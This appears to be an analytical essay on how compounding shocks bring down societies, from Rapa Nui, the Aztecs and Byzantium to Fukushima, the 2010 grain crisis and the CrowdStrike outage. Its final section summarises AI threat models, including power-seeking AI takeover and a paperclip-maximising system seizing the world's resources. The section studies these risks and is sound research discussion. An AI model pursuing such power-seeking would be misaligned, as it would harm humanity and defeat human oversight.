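*Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates how many people the island could have fed. Islanders grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, where stones kept the soil moist and added nutrients. Using satellite images, the researchers estimated that these gardens covered 0.76 square kilometres, compared with an earlier estimate of 4.9 to 21.1. They calculated that this area could support at most 3,901 people, which would rule out a population of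 15,000.

That calculation mistakenly uses an area of 760 hectares, but 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares. With the correct figure, the gardens could have fed only about 390 people. Since Europeans reported up to 3,000, most of the islanders' food must have come from somewhere else, and the area of the gardens is a poor guide to the largest possible population.

Other archaeologists had already raised similar doubts. In Science News' *A new study challenges the idea*, Christopher Stevenson objected that the satellite study missed gardens on the slopes of the largest volcano. Sarah Sherwood and Jo Anne Van Tilburg added that people also farmed fertile soil that needed no rocks. The DNA is therefore much stronger evidence against an early crash than the gardens are.

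Even the deforestation seems to have had more than one cause. *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats* (2025) argues that rats, which arrived with the settlers, prevented the palms from growing back while people cleared the forest. The two kinds of damage interacted, because a forest can recover from felling if enough seeds survive.

The island's population did crash later. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders. Only a few returned, and smallpox then spread through the island. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues cite an estimate that 110 people were left, although emigration also contributed to the decline. If 3,000 people had lived there before the raids, the population fell by about 96%.

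### Could invasion alone have destroyed the Aztecs and Incas?

The Spanish conquest is a stronger candidate than any of the droughts, because it undoubtedly ended the Aztec and Inca empires. Hoyer and colleagues nevertheless write that poor climate, epidemics and civil unrest had decimated both peoples even before the conquest. For the Aztecs, this timing can be misleading, because smallpox arrived with other Spaniards in 1520, a year after Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico. The Aztecs had also survived a terrible famine in the early 1450s and then greatly expanded their empire, so bad weather alone had not been enough to destroy them.

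The first Spanish attempt to control the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, failed. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox swept through the city that autumn and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. Cortés returned in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, especially from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. The city surrendered after a siege of nearly three months.

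The allies were probably essential, because so few Spaniards could not have blockaded a large island city alone. It is harder to say whether the smallpox epidemic was essential, because it weakened the defenders but also killed many of the Spaniards' Tlaxcalan allies. The Spanish defeat of 1520 does not settle whether an invasion without smallpox would have failed, since the Spaniards were trapped inside the city and had far fewer allies than they did a year later.

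In Peru, the emperor Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, perhaps from a European disease that had spread ahead of the Europeans. Two of his sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, then fought a civil war. Atahualpa had just won it in 1532 when Francisco Pizarro arrived with 168 men and took him prisoner. Huáscar's supporters helped the Spaniards, seeing them as useful allies against Atahualpa's generals. An expedition that small would have had little chance against a united empire.

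A united empire might still have lost, because Spain could keep sending expeditions while one decisive defeat could ruin the Incas. The Mapuche of southern Chile also suffered from European diseases, yet they destroyed the Spanish towns in their territory after 1598 and stayed independent until the late nineteenth century. They had no emperor or capital for the Spanish to capture. Invasion and new diseases together were therefore not enough to conquer every society, and the political organisation of the Aztecs and Incas may have made them easier to defeat.

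Europeans brought both soldiers and smallpox to Mexico. If the disease that killed Huayna Capac was European, they also unintentionally helped to start the Inca civil war. If we count causes by origin, the arrival of Europeans was a single shock that did most of the damage in both empires, through invasion, epidemic and internal conflict. But many subject peoples and neighbours already hated the Aztecs before the Europeans came, and without that hatred Cortés would have had far fewer allies.

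### How large a shock has to be

Haldon and colleagues conclude from four case studies that the decline or collapse of a society is "never monocausal". Four cases cannot prove that, and there is at least one good counterexample. In 1815, the eruption of Tambora buried a small kingdom at the foot of the volcano. Almost everyone there died, and their language died with them. The eruption alone explains the kingdom's collapse, whatever other problems it had.

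Tambora's kingdom and nineteenth-century Rapa Nui were both small enough for one disaster to reach nearly everyone. A large state usually has provinces that escape a drought, an eruption or an invading army, and it can use their food and taxes to help the rest. This is probably why it is so hard to find an empire that fell from a single cause. Some large eruptions may have brought down Chinese dynasties that had seemed fairly stable, but many of those falls were only changes of regime.

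Poland shows that a large society can withstand one serious stress for a long time. Haldon and colleagues report that its population grew steadily from the late Middle Ages to the mid-seventeenth century, despite the unstable and often cold weather of the Little Ice Age. Farmland doubled in area between 1533 and 1578. Then wars with Sweden, Russia and other neighbours, along with plague and famine, killed or drove away at least 30% of the people, and the economy collapsed. Cold weather alone was clearly not enough to cause the collapse. War alone might have been, but we can't tell, because Poland did not fight wars on that scale in a better climate.

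Some collapses may seem to have a single cause only because evidence of other causes is missing. The Pueblo peoples of the American south-west abandoned many settlements during a severe drought in the thirteenth century. Hoyer and colleagues cite later research showing that these communities were already in decline because of overpopulation, falling harvests and violence. Similarly, many archaeologists once thought the Classic Maya were largely peaceful, but they changed their minds after scholars learned to read the inscriptions, many of which describe wars.

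## Is "many causes" an explanation?

Citing many causes can explain a collapse if the account shows how the causes worked together and what would probably have happened without each of them. Most such accounts don't do this. Large states seldom fall from a single shock, but nearly every state has several troubles at any given time, so a list of troubles can't explain why one state fell and another survived.

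### The case for many causes

The geographer Karl Butzer (2012), in *Collapse, environment, and society*, compared five cases: the ends of Egypt's Old and New Kingdoms, Mesopotamia under Islamic rule, the Fayum oasis in Egypt, and Axum in Ethiopia. He concluded that collapse is "multicausal and rarely abrupt". He was arguing partly against Harvey Weiss, who had blamed sudden climate change for most past collapses, including Akkad's. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *It's Not the End of the World…*, Butzer calls that approach "simplistic environmental determinism".

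Butzer's account is better than a list because he gives each cause a role. Some weaken a state over decades or centuries, and others trigger a crisis once it is weak. In the Old Kingdom, kings gave courtiers tax-free estates, provincial governors grew rich, and Egypt lost its trade through the port of Byblos. The death of Pepi II, after a reign of more than ninety years, then probably led to a succession struggle, and poor Nile floods may have caused famine at about the same time. Central government broke down within a few decades, but civil strife continued on and off for about 300 years.

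He also explains why some societies recovered more easily than others. The Nile flooded natural basins and washed the salt out of them, so some Egyptians could keep farming even when the government neglected irrigation. Mesopotamia's canals needed constant, organised work. When that stopped, farmers left their villages to herd animals, and nobody rebuilt the system until the twentieth century. Egypt's losses after the Black Death show that its irrigation was fragile too, but people never had to abandon the valley.

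*Demystifying Collapse* (Haldon, Chase and colleagues, 2020) applies similar reasoning to the Byzantine Empire, which survived the Arab conquests despite losing perhaps two-thirds of its territory and up to three-quarters of its revenue in less than ten years. The paper attributes the empire's survival to defensible land, weather that happened to suit grain and livestock, efficient taxation, a shared Christian ideology, and provincial elites who depended on the emperor for their rank.

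### What a list leaves out

The German classicist Alexander Demandt catalogued 210 explanations for the fall of Rome. They include Christianity, lead poisoning and gout, as well as both centralisation and decentralisation. Demandt was recording what other people had proposed, so Rome didn't necessarily have 210 problems, but historians have many causes to choose from. Picking exactly three from the list gives about 1.5 million possible explanations, and many of them would sound reasonable.

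A list of causes also doesn't show which ones mattered. Butzer ranks his by how often they appear. Institutional failure came early in every case except possibly Axum, war was as important as climate, and soil erosion was much rarer. But his "institutional failure" covers incompetence, corruption, disputed successions and lost trade, and few premodern governments avoided all four for long. To learn whether institutional failure was dangerous, we would need to know how often badly run states survived. Butzer mentions four societies that came through serious trouble, including Iceland and colonial Mexico, but he doesn't say whether their institutions were better. Similarly, we can't tell whether four of the five reasons for Byzantium's survival would have been enough.

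When shocks interact, there may be no correct way to divide the blame among them, as with the 80,000 extra deaths in the imaginary province. We can still ask whether the province's government would have fallen without the drought, and that kind of question is usually more useful.

Almost any collapse will also seem to fit a theory of many causes once we know it happened. Suppose that ten kinds of trouble, such as drought, epidemic and disputed succession, each have a 30% chance of affecting a state in any fifty-year period. About 85% of states would then have had at least two of them in the fifty years before any given date, including dates when no state collapsed.

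Better records make the problem worse. If the surviving documents had a 50% chance of mentioning each trouble, we would find two or more troubles for only 46% of those states. Raising that chance to 90% would increase the figure to 80% for the same states.

This makes Butzer's conclusion less informative than it seems, because good records would make nearly any collapse look slow and complicated. Haldon and colleagues point out that the Ottoman and Spanish empires lost power over two or three centuries, and that historians rarely call this collapse, partly because they can follow it in detail. Historians might well use the word for a Bronze Age state known only from its ruins.

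New evidence can also remove causes from an explanation. Researchers once blamed a drier climate for the Byzantine withdrawal from the Negev desert. Chemical evidence later showed that the desert had been no greener in Roman times, and that livestock went on grazing much as before.

Putting causes into a story can also make weak links look stronger. Butzer used old shorelines and sediments from Lake Turkana, in East Africa, to estimate past Nile floods. Because the dates are rough, he calls it "possible but unproven" that low floods helped to trigger the Old Kingdom's collapse. But in his summary, he writes that low floods "probably" caused a severe food crisis that helped to trigger an economic breakdown.

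Studies that agree may also share the same mistake. Izdebski, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence of Interdisciplinary Environmental History*, describe a plague dataset that a team of mostly climate scientists published in 2012. The team took it from an incomplete 1970s catalogue that concentrated on western Europe. Many papers on the spread and effects of plague have since relied on the dataset.

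### Did anything collapse at all?

Some archaeologists think the search for causes often starts from a false description of what happened. Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee edited *Questioning Collapse* (2009), a book of essays written largely in reply to Jared Diamond. It argues that people usually survived the end of a state, adapted, and kept much of their culture. Guy Middleton argues in *Understanding Collapse* that states and ruling classes may collapse but whole civilisations rarely do, and that modern writers often turn complicated histories into warnings about their own time.

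Middleton is also one of the researchers behind *Demystifying Collapse*, which would keep the word for changes that meet four conditions:

1. The society loses the main groups, institutions and economic relationships that defined it.
2. This happens within years or decades, not centuries.
3. The effects last longer than the society's normal ups and downs, and are irreversible.
4. The society loses a large part of its assets, such as population, trade, knowledge and government.

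Anything slower or more uneven is a "transformation". By this definition, neither Byzantium nor the Khmer Empire collapsed. The Khmer elite gradually left the capital at Angkor, but the state continued elsewhere. Haldon and colleagues think that the Classic Maya did collapse, but they date the breakdown to between 780 and 950. At 170 years, even their example of a real collapse seems too slow to meet their second condition.

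A slow transformation can still be a catastrophe. Butzer reports that the population of lower Mesopotamia fell by as much as 95% between its peak under the Sasanid Persians and the Mongol sack of Baghdad in 1258. The Maya lowlands had at least three million people in the seventh century, and most of the interior later emptied. Many of these people, or their descendants, may have moved away, but it would be odd to describe such losses with a word that makes them sound mild.

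Post-Roman Britain shows how two descriptions of the same change can both be right. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins stresses that coins, good pottery and mortared buildings largely disappeared there in the fifth century. In Grist's *Climate change has toppled some civilizations but not others. Why?* (2024), the historian Dagomar Degroot points out that people became larger and healthier after Roman rule ended. Survivors could have eaten better while losing most of what they used to buy. We also can't tell from their skeletons how many other people died.

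A state can also survive by shifting hardship onto its people. *The Social Burden of Resilience* (Izdebski, Mordechai and White, 2018) examines the sixth-century Roman, tenth-century Byzantine and sixteenth-century Ottoman empires, and finds that the measures that helped each state through environmental shocks placed unequal burdens on people lower in society. When we call a society resilient, we therefore have to say whether we mean its government or its people.

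### Which cases get studied

Historians of climate have written far more about disasters than about societies that coped. Grist reports that a 2021 review led by Degroot found 77% of studies of climate and society emphasised catastrophe and 10% emphasised resilience.

This ratio of nearly eight to one could arise even if the two outcomes were equally common, as long as historians were about eight times as likely to write about a catastrophe. To measure this bias, we would need a separate count of how societies fared after climate shocks, including those no historian has written about. In *Understanding Resilience in the History of Climate Change* (2020), Degroot suspects that the bias is strong because researchers have concentrated on farming empires during periods of bad harvests.

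Correcting this bias can create the opposite one. Degroot recalls looking for case studies that would each show a population coping with climate change, partly because he worried that his students had begun to see collapse as inevitable. Such cases prove that societies could cope, but they don't establish that societies usually did.

### Four tests for compounding

Four tests show how good the evidence is that two shocks compounded each other:

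1. **Dates:** the evidence establishes which event came first.
2. **Link:** a document or physical trace shows one shock making another worse.
3. **Comparison:** similar societies, or the same society at another time, had only some of the shocks.
4. **Counterfactual:** someone says what would have happened without one of the shocks, clearly enough for evidence to count against it.

Many causal claims fail because the events are poorly dated. In *The history of climate and society*, Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2022) write that a sound chronology is necessary but not sufficient to show cause. According to *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021), most discussions of climate and collapse rely on broadly dated climate records or archaeology, or on records of climate conditions whose effect on society is uncertain.

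Poor dates can undermine an otherwise good argument. *The abrupt climate change near 4,400 yr BP on the cultural transition* (2016) argues that local wars and famines cannot explain why distant cultures collapsed at about the same time, so a global change in climate is a more likely cause. That would be persuasive if the collapses had coincided, but Haldon and colleagues report that towns in the Levant declined over centuries, before Egypt's Old Kingdom began, and that a new state was forming in China during the supposed global disaster.

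Researchers also need evidence for links that seem obvious. Many climate histories assume that bad weather raised food prices, which then caused unrest. Degroot and the climate scientist Kevin Anchukaitis compared weather with the prices of staple crops in China, India and several parts of Europe. They found that prices didn't correlate with temperature, and that they rose with unusual rainfall or drought only in a few extreme years. Degroot cautions that the data may have been too crude to show a link. Even so, we can't assume that an ordinary dry year made food expensive.

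Peter Heather argues that without the barbarian invasions, there is no reason to think the western Roman Empire would have ended in the fifth century. The empire survived several costly civil wars in the fourth century, which supports his counterfactual, although the government had more money and territory then.

Here is how ten claims do on the tests, with "partly" meaning that the evidence is incomplete or disputed:

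| Claim | Dates | Link | Comparison | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought and political conflict ended the Hittite Empire | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Lost trade and revolt ended the Greek palaces | No | No | No | No |
| Drought, plague and invasion broke up Rome for a time in the third century | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Invasion and civil war ended the western Roman Empire | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
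| War with Persia made the Arab conquests worse for Byzantium | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Plague and labour-intensive irrigation impoverished Egypt | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Eruptions and war together toppled Chinese dynasties | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Drought, taxes and rebellion cost the Ming Beijing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Drought and war emptied the Classic Maya cities | Partly | No | Partly | No |
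| Invasion and smallpox ended the Aztec Empire | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

None of the claims passes all four tests. The comparison test is the hardest, because historians can rarely find two similar states where only one had a particular shock. The Ming survived an earlier drought, for example, but they had far fewer wars to pay for at the time. England had plague without an irrigation system like Egypt's, but its landlords also differed from Egypt's.

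A claim can fail these tests and still be true. Lost trade may have helped to ruin the Greek palaces, for example, but their clerks left no letters about it. The tests therefore favour societies that wrote a lot down.

The evidence that shocks made one another worse is about as good for Byzantium and Egypt, whose states survived, as for the Ming and the Aztecs, whose states fell. Showing this compounding is therefore not enough to explain a collapse. We also need an independent measure of how much harm the state could bear, which historians rarely have.

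Modern disasters should be easier to study because we know their dates and can compare many places, but few people have done this yet. *Scoping review of the societal impacts of compound climate events* (2025) found only 28 studies published between 2001 and 2023, and 15 of them were about recurring events, mostly repeated floods or droughts.

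## Do modern connected societies fail differently?

Modern connected societies do fail differently in some ways. A failure can now cross the world in minutes, and it can strike thousands of organisations at once because they all use the same product. But rich modern states have recovered from local disasters far better than most premodern states could have. They are in the most danger when a failure is so widespread that nobody is left unharmed to help.

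### Counting shocks in 175 countries

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *The dynamics of polycrisis* summarises one of the few attempts to count overlapping shocks in the modern world, by Louis Delannoy and colleagues (2025). They combined existing records for 175 countries from 1970 to 2019 and sorted the shocks into six types: climatic, geophysical, ecological, economic, technological and conflict-related. They counted two shocks as co-occurring if both struck the same country in the same year.

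By this measure, co-occurrence rose a great deal between 1970 and 2000, then levelled off or fell slightly. The early rise may partly reflect better records, because the researchers counted pairs of shocks. If a country had eight kinds of shock every year but recorded only four, they would count six pairs instead of 28.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre reports that up to 75% of shocks in Asia co-occur, compared with 25% in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, but it doesn't explain how it calculated these percentages. The researchers used a different scale, on which 100% would mean that every country had every kind of shock every year. Asia peaked at about 1.75% on that scale, and the other regions at between 0.5% and 1%. Part of the gap may come from the size of countries such as China and India, where two unrelated disasters can easily happen in the same year.

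Two shocks in one country and year need not interact. A country that had a flood in 60% of years and a terrorist attack in 50% would have both in 30% of years by chance alone. The most common pairs in the data mainly involve the most common shocks, as expected if many overlaps were coincidences. The count also ignores severity. A disaster can qualify by killing ten people, so a bus crash and a flood 1,000 km apart could count as an overlap. Delannoy and colleagues acknowledge that co-occurrence does not imply a causal link.

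We therefore have to follow individual cascades to find out whether modern shocks make one another worse. The technological shocks in the data include plane crashes, factory explosions and oil spills, but there is no category for software failures.

### Japan in 2011

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. The reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shut down automatically, but the earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, so the cooling pumps had to run on diesel generators. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high knocked out all but one of the generators. Three reactors melted down over the next few days, and hydrogen explosions wrecked buildings and delayed repairs. More than 150,000 people left their homes.

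About 18,500 people died or went missing, nearly all because of the tsunami. Officials attribute more than 2,000 later deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the evacuation and other hardships.

The one surviving generator kept two other reactors at the plant cool. Workers pumped seawater into the damaged reactors and reconnected the plant to the grid within two weeks, and the government declared the reactors stable in December. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicentre and faced a tsunami almost as high, but it stood on higher ground and kept a connection to the grid. It shut down safely and sheltered people who had lost their homes. The comparison shows that the earthquake and tsunami were not enough to cause a meltdown at a better-protected plant. Historians of the Bronze Age have no comparison like this.

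Recovery times ranged from weeks to decades. The region's high-speed railway fully reopened in seven weeks, and factories regained most of their lost output within months. But by May 2012 Japan had shut down its other reactors one by one, temporarily losing the source of more than a quarter of its electricity. Imported fuel and energy saving prevented long blackouts. Ten years after the disaster, tens of thousands of people still had not gone home, and dismantling the plant will take decades.

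### From a Russian drought to the Arab uprisings

In the summer of 2010, Russia had its highest temperatures in 130 years. Climate Diplomacy's *Droughts and the Grain Export Ban in Russia* reports that drought and fires cut the country's grain harvest from 97 million tonnes to about 60 million. According to the IMF's *Wheat Price Jump a Supply Shock That Should Unwind* (2010), wheat prices rose by almost 85% in two months, although world production was likely to fall by only about 5%. The world had seen eight declines that large in fifty years. The United Nations estimated that the harvest of all cereals was down by just 1% (The Moscow Times, 2010).

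Russia banned grain exports in August 2010 and kept the ban until the end of June 2011. *Export restrictions and food market instability* (Anderson, Martin and Nelgen, 2010) reports that Ukraine, Belarus, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan also restricted or banned wheat exports. It says that Russia's announcement triggered the price rise, but news of the bad harvest must have caused much of the rise first, because the announcement came in early August, just as the two months measured by the IMF were ending. *The Impact of Russia's 2010 Grain Export Ban* (Welton, 2011) concludes that the ban then pushed world prices higher without lowering food prices in Russia.

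Egypt had been paying $183 a tonne for Russian wheat and now had to pay about $280 for French and American wheat. In Pakistan the price of wheat rose by 16%, which Climate Diplomacy attributes to the ban. But floods had also just affected about 20 million people in Pakistan, and they probably caused some of that increase.

Large wheat stocks, good harvests of other crops and extra exports from the United States, Europe and Australia helped limit the shortage. Russia had a much better harvest in 2011 and started exporting again in July. The grain shock therefore lasted about a year, but it did more damage than the IMF had expected in September 2010, when it thought the effect on other foods would be limited. Six months later, world food prices reached a record high, according to New Security Beat.

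By then, protesters had overthrown the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East* (Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam, 2011) argues that high food prices triggered the unrest, and puts the probability that the two coincided by chance at less than 6%. This is weak evidence. If we treat the uprisings as a single event, 6% could just mean that prices were very high in about 15 of the 257 months examined. Anything else that first happened in those months would pass the same test. Food prices had also soared in 2008, and the same rulers survived. *High Food Prices an Unlikely Cause* (Cincotta, 2014) doubts that prices started the uprisings.

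The evidence from Egypt makes the last link look even weaker. In MERIP's *Overstating Climate Change in Egypt's Uprising* (2018), the geographer Jessica Barnes points out that about 90% of Egyptians ate subsidised bread every day, and its price had not changed since 1989. People were angry about shortages of this bread, but research in Egypt attributed the shortages mainly to poor grain storage and to bakers selling subsidised flour on the black market. Barnes concedes that rising prices for other bread had an indirect effect, because they led more people to queue for the subsidised loaves.

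The Russian drought's effect on Egypt's import bill is well documented, but its contribution to the revolution is plausible and unproven. Expensive food can cause political trouble. *Agricultural Windfalls and the Seasonality of Political Violence in Africa* (2022) cites earlier research showing that it reduces real incomes in cities and increases grievances. But Egypt's government had kept the main loaf cheap, and Egyptians had plenty of other reasons to revolt, including poverty, corruption and decades of autocratic rule.

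### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. This was a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at the same time because they share one component or flaw, rather than a domino effect, in which each failure causes the next.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how it happened:

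1. A bug in the company's checking software let a faulty file through.
2. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released the file without trying it on a small group of customers first.
3. The file made the security software read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. It did not affect computers that were offline during that time or those running Mac or Linux. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was still widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services.

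Withdrawing the file stopped new crashes, but many computers that had already crashed kept crashing when they restarted, so someone had to fix them by hand. At 15 minutes each, repairing all 8.5 million would have taken technicians more than 2 million hours. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the affected software was running again after ten days. Delta Air Lines cancelled roughly 7,000 flights over five days, while its main American rivals recovered sooner from the same fault. Even in a common-mode failure, the harm depends partly on how well each organisation can recover.

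CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The small, frequent updates that defined which threats the software looked for had neither protection. Four earlier updates of this type had worked, which made the company more confident about the fifth. Sending the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines first would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike promised to stagger these updates in future.

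The outage was also an easy case in some respects. It was an accident, the company soon knew what had caused it, and the fault didn't spread from one computer to another. A deliberate attack, with or without AI, might differ in all three ways.

### The long setback of 1914 to 1945

None of these cascades did nearly as much damage as the world wars and the Great Depression. Davies (2024), in *From Regions to the World*, calls the years from 1914 to 1945 a truly global crisis because trade, finance and diplomacy had joined most of the world into one system. The First World War helped destroy the German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires and left Europe with debts that it relied heavily on American loans to pay. When the lending dried up, banks failed across central Europe, and mass unemployment helped the Nazis win power. Davies argues that governments made the crisis worse and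 encouraged wars over resources when they withdrew from world trade to protect themselves. The Second World War then killed roughly 70 million people. Western Europe's total output had largely recovered by about 1950, but trade did not regain its 1913 share of the world economy until around the 1970s. These linked wars, financial failures and political breakdowns began in some of the richest and best-organised states in the world.

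### What has changed since premodern times

| | Most premodern states | Rich modern states | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Plague took about four years to cross Europe | A software fault can cross the world in minutes | Raises it |
| Reserves | Many families grew their own food but had little to spare | Cities need constant deliveries, but governments can borrow and import | Mixed |
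| Shared systems | Mostly local, with exceptions such as Rome's African grain | Many countries share software, finance and supply chains | Raises it |
| Scientific knowledge | Nobody knew what caused plague | Antibiotics can cure it | Lowers it |
| State capacity | Taxes were usually a small share of output | Taxes are often a third of output or more | Mostly lowers it |
| Outside help | Slow and limited | Large and fast | Lowers it, unless the failure is global |

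Speed is most dangerous when harm spreads faster than people can repair it. The CrowdStrike file did its damage in little more than an hour, but the repairs took days. But fast communication also spreads warnings and solutions, whereas a medieval town could not learn within the hour how its neighbours were dealing with the plague.

Davies argues that modern systems have cut spare capacity to become more efficient, so a fairly small disruption can cause shortages or sharp price rises. Grain markets are evidence for this, but governments and traders can rebuild reserves. Wheat stocks were larger in 2010 than before the food crisis of 2008, and they absorbed part of that year's shock. Households have changed more. When the western Roman Empire fell, most of its people were farmers who could go on feeding themselves if armies left them alone. In a rich country today, only a few per cent of workers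 farm, and they need fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. The same political collapse could therefore kill a much larger share of the population now.

Scientific knowledge is probably the clearest improvement, but only if people act on it. In 2008, engineers at the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi calculated that a tsunami there could be more than 15 metres high, but the company had not raised its defences by 2011. Davies is more pessimistic about medicine, arguing that health systems coped worse with COVID-19 than with the "equally serious" influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. But COVID-19 killed several times as large a share of the world's population as either of them, and a deadlier disease can overwhelm a better health system. Scientists also developed effective COVID-19 vaccines within a year.

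The benefits of state capacity are clearest where it is missing. Haiti's 2010 earthquake released about a thousandth of the energy of Japan's 2011 earthquake, yet it killed more than 100,000 people, partly because many buildings were badly made. But strong states can also do more harm. Governments in 1914 could raise taxes, conscript millions of men and keep them supplied for years, which made the First World War far more destructive than any war most premodern rulers could have fought.

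Davies concludes that a modern global collapse is less likely than the collapse of an isolated ancient society but would be much worse. This is reasonable, though there has been only one fully global system to study, and by his account it has had only one crisis on the scale of 1914 to 1945. CrisisDB can't supply more evidence, because its cases end in the early twentieth century.

### When there is nobody left to help

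Tainter argues that a complex society is less likely to collapse completely if it has equally complex neighbours, because they will step in. Davies gives the United States as the twentieth-century example. It had suffered badly in the Depression, but its factories and farms survived the Second World War almost untouched, so it could help Western Europe and Japan rebuild. Neighbours can also step in by conquest, as in Davies's other example, the Arab conquest of the Middle East, which kept complex societies going under new rulers.

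Outside help can also bring new dangers. United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, months after the earthquake, and the disease killed nearly 10,000 people. Still, countries usually do better with outside help than without it, and a global failure could make that help unavailable.

Suppose that each of ten countries has a 5% chance of a disastrous year. If their disasters are independent, five or more countries will be in trouble at once only about once in 16,000 years. Now suppose that a shared system fails once a century, on average, and all ten suffer together, while their separate disasters become slightly rarer so that each country's total risk is still 5%. Five or more will now be in trouble about once a century. Because each country has disasters no more often than before, it would see little in its own history to show that the countries it relies on for help had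 become much less reliable.

The early months of COVID-19 were a mild example. Nearly every country wanted masks, medicines and ventilators at once, and by April 2020 about 80 governments had restricted exports, mostly of medical supplies. Like the grain bans, these restrictions made supplies harder to get for countries that had to import them.

Even worldwide shocks have usually left some places able to help others. COVID-19 peaked at different times in different places, and the CrowdStrike update affected less than 1% of Windows computers. A failure would remove nearly all outside help only if it reached almost every country at about the same time and outlasted their reserves. Few cities could feed themselves for ten months without deliveries, so an outage of that length would be much harder to survive than one of ten days.

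## How could AI make other crises worse?

AI could start a crisis, leave a society less able to cope with one, or intensify one that has already begun. History offers good evidence that a weakened government makes later shocks more harmful, but very little evidence that a severe crisis can become a permanent catastrophe for humanity, the outcome that two prominent accounts of this danger describe. AI could also help societies recover, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

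### Three roles for AI

In a port city that uses AI to schedule ships and plan emergency services, AI could contribute to a crisis in three ways. It could be the first shock, if the scheduling system fails and food deliveries stop. It could be a slow stress that weakens the city's response, if software has replaced experienced emergency planners over ten years and then can't handle a particular flood. Or it could amplify an existing crisis, if fake AI-generated evacuation orders send thousands of drivers onto the wrong roads after a flood begins.

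In the earlier formulas, AI that starts crises raises λ (the rate of shocks), AI that weakens the response raises τ (the recovery time), and AI that amplifies a crisis raises r (the strength of a feedback loop).

Engineers can often trace a failed scheduling system to its cause. Showing that AI was a slow stress is much harder, because we would need to compare the city with a similar one that had kept its planners. To show that AI amplified the flood, we would need to estimate how many people would have died without the fake orders.

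### Bales's polycrisis model

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how a cluster of AI harms could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Examples include extinction, a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

He starts from three assumptions about the coming decades:

- Many governments, companies and other human institutions continue to share power.
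- Society changes quickly, but people can keep up, at least with the help of AI tools.
- AI agents become common, but none pursues its goal without limit.

He also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and widespread. He doesn't defend these assumptions, so the model applies only if the future starts out roughly like this. The argument then makes three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct harms.
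2. The harms will interact, making the total damage much greater.
3. The total damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

The harms include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Most would not come close to ending civilisation by themselves. Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack, for example, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. His argument therefore depends heavily on how harms interact.

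Bales proposes that some harms would reduce society's general capacity to respond, which would make the others worse. This could happen in four ways:

- **A broken social contract:** unemployment and inequality produce frustrated people who want elite positions, and they lead an alienated public against the government.
- **Exhaustion:** dealing with AI harms uses up money, staff and attention. COVID-19 did this to British hospitals, which had little spare capacity at the worst times.
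- **Elite inaction:** rich people protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so they have less reason to solve the problem.
- **Confusion:** disinformation and rapid change make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

A society weakened in these ways would also cope badly with a war or an epidemic unrelated to AI. Bales mentions this only in a footnote, because he is mainly interested in how AI harms worsen one another. But it may be the easier case to support from history, since many past states were weakened, though none by AI.

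He then suggests three routes from a polycrisis to existential catastrophe. In one, a few people, companies or countries use AI to gain extreme and lasting power. In another, organisations hand more and more decisions to AI because any group that stopped using it would fall behind. The AI serves narrow interests or pursues measurable targets such as GDP at the expense of human wellbeing. The last route is a takeover by AI systems that seek power, which would be easier in a society that had already given AI a lot of control and could no longer organise a response.

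Bales argues only that all this is plausible enough to study, much as NASA examines how a mission could fail without predicting that it will. He also deliberately leaves out AI's benefits. He sets aside the possibility that AI will help defenders more than hackers, and notes that a dramatic accident could lead to regulation that prevents other harms. So we can't use the model to judge whether AI will make societies more or less fragile overall.

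A conclusion that depends on several plausible claims can still be unlikely. If each of the three claims had a 30% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be less than 3%. But even a 3% chance of existential catastrophe would be alarming, so this is a reason to estimate the probabilities rather than dismiss the model.

### Kasirzadeh's slow route to collapse

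*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe with an "accumulative" one. A common example of the decisive kind is a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to make as many as possible. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

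| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local trouble |
| Spread | Quickly reaches almost everything | Follows particular links between systems |
| Course | Accelerates with nothing to stop it | Resilience declines slowly, then a trigger causes collapse |

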